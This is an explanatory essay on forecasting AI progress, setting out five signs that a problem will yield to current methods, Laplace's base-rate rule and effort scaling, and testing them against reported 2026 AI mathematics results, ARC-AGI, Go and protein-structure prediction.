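His largest admitted surprise was how quickly SpaceX increased flights of its Falcon 9 rocket, given how complicated the hardware is. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. So progress in physical technology isn't always slow. Falcon 9 already worked in 2018, and SpaceX had to repeat and improve flights it knew how to make, whereas companies that want to sell household robots don't yet have one that works.

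Brooks attributes his forecasting successes to separating the speed of new research ideas from the speeds of hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. He thinks other forecasters often see one of these moving fast and assume the rest will too. In 2025 he added five predictions for the decade to the end of 2035, including that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He hasn't defined a test for that, so people could disagree about whether he was right if a robot can fold laundry but can't tie shoelaces.

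## Signs that a problem will yield

At the end of 2025, household robots and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, both looked well beyond AI. Progress on household robots is still stalled, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude posted a proof of the hypothesis, which has since passed checks by several independent programs. Forecasters try to tell such problems apart in advance by looking for features that make a problem suitable for current training methods.

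### Five signs and the reasons for them

A cheap, accurate way to check answers probably matters most, because a system that is usually wrong can still be useful if someone can pick out its correct answers. Suppose a system solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $10. If software checks each answer for $1, a solution costs about $11,000. If a specialist needs a week to check each answer, at $3,000 a week, a solution costs about $3 million. The check also has to reject nearly all wrong answers, because if it accepts 1% of them, about ten wrong answers will pass for every correct one.

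It also helps if developers can generate practice data. A program can play Go against itself, or invent variations on a theorem and try to prove them, so it never runs out of examples. Developers can't generate real patients or lawsuits this way.

A score above zero means that the model sometimes succeeds, so reinforcement learning has successful attempts to reinforce. If scores also rise with scale, more computing power should bring further gains even without a new idea.

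Progress by several different methods is a sign that a problem will yield, because success doesn't depend on one idea or one company. This sign is weaker if all the methods will run into the same obstacle.

Finally, a problem is more likely to yield when mistakes during training do little harm. A failed proof only wastes computing time. Driving meets the requirement that results be easy to check, since a crash is easy to detect, but developers can't let a driverless car crash a million times on real roads.

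### The claim that a task needs real understanding

Forecasters have often made poor predictions by arguing that AI won't manage a task soon because the task takes intuition, real understanding or a conceptual breakthrough.

In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every situation, and that computers would therefore do best where success is measurable. Erdil points out that deep learning proved the first claim wrong, since language models do many things that no programmer could write rules for. Measurable success still matters, but now because developers can train models on it.

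The gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight turned out to be smaller than Todd expected. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that this would happen soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

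Some tasks do need a new idea. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take either new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He may have been right, but AI can help find new connections too, so knowing that a problem needs one doesn't tell a forecaster how long it will take to solve.

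The argument also tends to leave out the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, from the 1980s, that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, but hardly any time to refine scientific reasoning. On these grounds, Erdil argued in March 2025 that AI would match people at scientific reasoning sooner than many economists assumed. Progress in mathematics and household robotics has fitted that prediction so far, although much of science depends on slow experiments.

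### A base rate for problems with no trend

Some problems have no scores to extrapolate because every attempt has failed. A forecaster can still start from how long such a problem has gone unsolved, using a rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

Suppose the chance of a solution is the same unknown number p every year, and that before seeing any evidence, the forecaster considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, which averages 1/(N + 1) over all values of p. The chance of N + 5 failures averages 1/(N + 6). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next five years also fail, (N + 1)/(N + 6), so

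chance of success in the next five years = 5/(N + 6).

A problem that has gone unsolved for 10 years has a 31% chance of being solved in the next five. After 50 years, the chance is 9%. For the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 166 years at the end of 2025, it was 3%.

The rule works badly for new problems. With N = 0 it gives 83%, which would be absurd for most problems posed yesterday. Its estimate also depends on when the count starts. Counting from 1859 gives 3%, but counting only the years in which AI systems have been good enough to try, perhaps one year by the end of 2025, gives 71%.

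Pooling similar problems gives a steadier estimate. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Mathematicians solved one early on, and the other six were still unsolved at the end of 2025. That is one success in about 153 problem-years. If all seven are equally hard, Laplace's method gives a 7% chance that at least one of the remaining six is solved in a given year, and a 30% chance over five years. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. Their estimate was in line with the historical pace, so they had allowed little for the progress AI had made.

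### Why a rise in effort breaks the rule

Laplace's rule counts years, but progress depends on the work people and machines do in them. If each unit of work has the same unknown chance of success, the chance over a coming period is roughly

future work / (past work + future work).

A problem that has resisted 50 years of steady work has a 9% chance of being solved in the next five years if work continues at the same pace. If the pace increases tenfold, those five years will contain as much work as the previous 50, and the chance rises to 50%. If the pace instead doubles every year from now on, they will contain as much work as 62 years at the old pace, and the chance is about 55%. For a problem on which work has doubled every year from the start and continues to do so, the chance is about 97%, however old the problem is.

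The effort put into a problem can grow abruptly, as it did with the Navier–Stokes problem. The question, open for about 90 years, was whether the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid can become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI set around 10,000 AI agents to work on it at once, and they reached a solution after 88 hours, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* The software developer Simon Willison notes that the run produced 300 billion tokens, which would have cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

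The run took 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work. Suppose mathematicians had previously put in the equivalent of 20 full-time people for 90 years, which is a guess. If an agent's hour was worth as much as a mathematician's, the chance of a solution during the run was about 20%. If it was worth a tenth as much, the chance was 2.4%. Counting only calendar time gives a chance of about one in 9,000.

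These figures are not evidence that enough agents can solve any problem. Ten thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same approach. Past work also uses up the promising ideas, so further work may be less likely to succeed. OpenAI also had some encouragement. It says it began after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on related equations. Earlier mathematicians, including Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had also spent several years studying how an outside force can make a fluid break down.

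### The signs in mathematics before the results came

Forecasters could have seen all five signs in mathematics by the end of 2025. Lean, a programming language, provides the check. A mathematician writes each step of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that the step follows from the previous ones.

Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million statements in Lean. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar ones for practice. Another Google system, AlphaEvolve, had a language model write many candidate solutions as programs, kept the best 10% and repeated this tens of thousands of times. It rediscovered the best known answer on most of 67 problems and found a better one on some. The mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee told the newspaper that even if eight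 of AlphaEvolve's ten ideas are wrong, the other two can lead to new research. A third method, general reasoning models that write ordinary mathematical prose, had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt claimed that GPT-5 had solved an open problem on its own, though peer review was still pending.

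FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, had a best score of about 5% when it came out in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the Chinese news site QbitAI. The set changed slightly between the two scores, because in June Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems and cut the total from 50 to 43, but the faults can't explain much of the rise. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if Tier 4 had the same share and nobody could solve any of the faulty ones, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original set.

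A forecaster who recognised the signs could easily have underestimated the speed of progress. If Tier 4 scores had risen at the 2025 pace of the main FrontierMath set, measured in log-odds, they would have taken about six years to go from 5% to 97.6%. Lee was also cautious, putting AI at the level of a bright graduate student in November 2025 and thinking it might reach that of a postdoctoral researcher within a few years.

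The first famous results of 2026 were mostly counterexamples. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. In July, Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is also a counterexample, a single flow that breaks down. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and people can often check it more easily than a long proof.

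### What people and programs have verified

On 8 September, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Clay institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI claims to have proved both C and D. Its solution is a vortex that keeps getting narrower and faster. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, and Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI says it will not claim the money.

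Lean accepted the proof, but the paper is 166 pages long, and the day after the announcement the physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it by hand (Science News, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own.

OpenAI's large release followed on 6 October. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in it and Understanding AI counts 706, so any count of the problems solved needs a definition. The most important result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs where the function equals zero. Apart from well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, all of them have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis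 is the weaker claim that the real part never exceeds some fixed number below 1.

Number theorists have worked through the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, unlike most of the other proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new concepts. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

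On 20 November, Alpöge posted his proof of the full hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Experts couldn't follow the note. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore certified four things: that the hypothesis is stated correctly; that the code compiles, as dozens of people have confirmed; that it proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools; and that several separately written checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs, relative to standard set theory, that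 they can't accept a false proof.

The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll added it long before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit this one. They describe how they did it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has published records of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks also cover a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not broader versions.

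| Claim | Confirmed so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepts a proof of breakdown under a smooth outside force | Whether OpenAI's result extends to a fluid with no force on it |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI, October) | Experts have worked through the argument | What follows from it |
| OpenAI's other October results | Many have Lean proofs | The ones without; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day |
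| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Several programs accept the proof, and its statement is the right one | Human understanding of the proof, and the prize |
| Generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions | The programs in Sutherland's records accept it | Broader families of functions |

The Riemann proof is therefore almost certainly correct, although nobody fully understands it yet. Reading its code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, which would take less than three days to read at that speed but much longer to understand.

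The Clay institute normally requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize. In December it had not decided whether to award it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

### How far the signs would have helped

The median date for a problem of this kind in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was about 2054. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies about a 4.5% chance within two years, so the result was surprising but still possible under the survey's forecast. A forecaster using only the five signs would have expected AI to solve many open problems by 2031, which is much closer to what happened.

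The signs would have been far less useful for predicting which problems would yield, because they apply to research mathematics as a whole, and the Riemann hypothesis itself showed no trend. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove it, and Claude instead improved a bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved". Alpöge posted his proof about three months later. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help.

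How much of the proof to credit to AI is also debatable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A forecast about AI working alone might cover the Navier–Stokes result but not this one.

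On the same day, colleagues of Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his unfinished draft of a rival proof, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* If the proof holds up, a human was about to prove the hypothesis anyway, so AI's proof is weaker evidence of a sudden change in what is possible. The long time the hypothesis had gone unproved would then also have been a poor guide to how close human mathematicians were.

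### ARC-AGI

The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles new problems rather than how much it remembers. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions.

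When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored under 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% that December, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5%, though people can solve every game in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

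Three of the five signs were present from the start: software scores the answers, developers can create their own puzzles and games, and mistakes have almost no consequences. Near-zero scores are weak evidence against rapid progress when a problem has the other signs, though the near-zero scores at launch would have suggested that progress was years away. A model may score zero because it lacks the ability or because of a smaller problem, such as losing track of what it has already tried. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's tools for managing a model's working notes.

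Chollet designed his tests to require something like real understanding, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the newest models have it. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. But a prediction that scores would stay low because models lacked understanding would have been wrong for all three versions of the test.

### Go and protein structure

In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Go has far more positions than chess, and strong players say they rely on intuition. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

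Go has all five signs. The rules determine who won, a program can play itself without limit, and losing does no harm. From about 2006, programs that explored many random continuations of a game improved steadily, and by 2013 one had beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Other researchers were teaching neural networks to predict expert moves. Even so, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, guessed in 2014 that a win without a head start might take another ten years. AlphaGo did it in under two by combining the two approaches.

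Protein structure prediction fits this pattern less well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the shape from the sequence. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, so checking predictions and collecting new data were both slow. But laboratories had published about 170,000 structures over half a century, and since 1994 a contest called CASP had tested predictions every two years against structures that were not yet public.

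On CASP's hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed at or below about 40 out of 100 for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. In 2018, Laplace's rule, counting from the first contest, would have given a 17% chance of a solution within five years. Someone who also considered that year's sudden rise would have given a much higher chance. The solution covers the shapes of most single proteins, but predicting how they move or how a drug binds to them is still harder.

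### Signs chosen after the event

These signs look more reliable in hindsight than they would have in advance. Anyone who studies Go, proteins and mathematics after the successes will find features they share, and may overlook problems that have the same features but didn't yield. The table includes some of those problems.

| Sign | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, accurate check | Open mathematical problems, 2025 | AI solved many in 2026 |
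| Cheap, accurate check | Factoring the numbers behind RSA encryption | No known fast method on ordinary computers |
| Unlimited practice data | Go | AI beat a top player in 2016 |
| Unlimited practice data | Image classifiers under deliberate attack | Slow progress up to 2025 |
| Scores above zero and rising | Protein structure, 2018 | Largely solved for single proteins in 2020 |
| Scores near zero | ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 62.7% six months later |
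| Several methods making progress | Mathematics, 2025 | Results from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Costly mistakes | Driverless cars | Many years later than companies had forecast |
| "Needs real understanding" | Go, ARC-AGI, open mathematical problems | AI succeeded anyway |

Factoring large numbers remains intractable even though it has several signs of a problem that will yield. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, a computer can create endless practice problems, and mistakes do no harm. Programs already factor small numbers, several methods exist, and more computing power lets them handle somewhat larger ones. These advantages have not been enough because the difficulty grows so fast with the size of the number. A forecaster therefore also has to ask how quickly a problem gets harder as its size increases.

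A made-up example shows how large the hindsight error can be. Suppose AI solves 20 of 100 hard problems within five years. Of those 20, 16 had all five signs at the start, but so did 24 of the 80 that AI didn't solve. Someone who looks only at the successes will find that 80% had the signs, but a forecaster who picks every problem with the signs will pick 40 and be right about 16 of them, or 40%. That is twice the 20% base rate.

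To measure how well these signs predict success, forecasters would have to list problems in advance, record which signs each one has, and count the failures as well as the successes. For OpenAI's October results, they would need to know how many problems its system tried and failed to solve.
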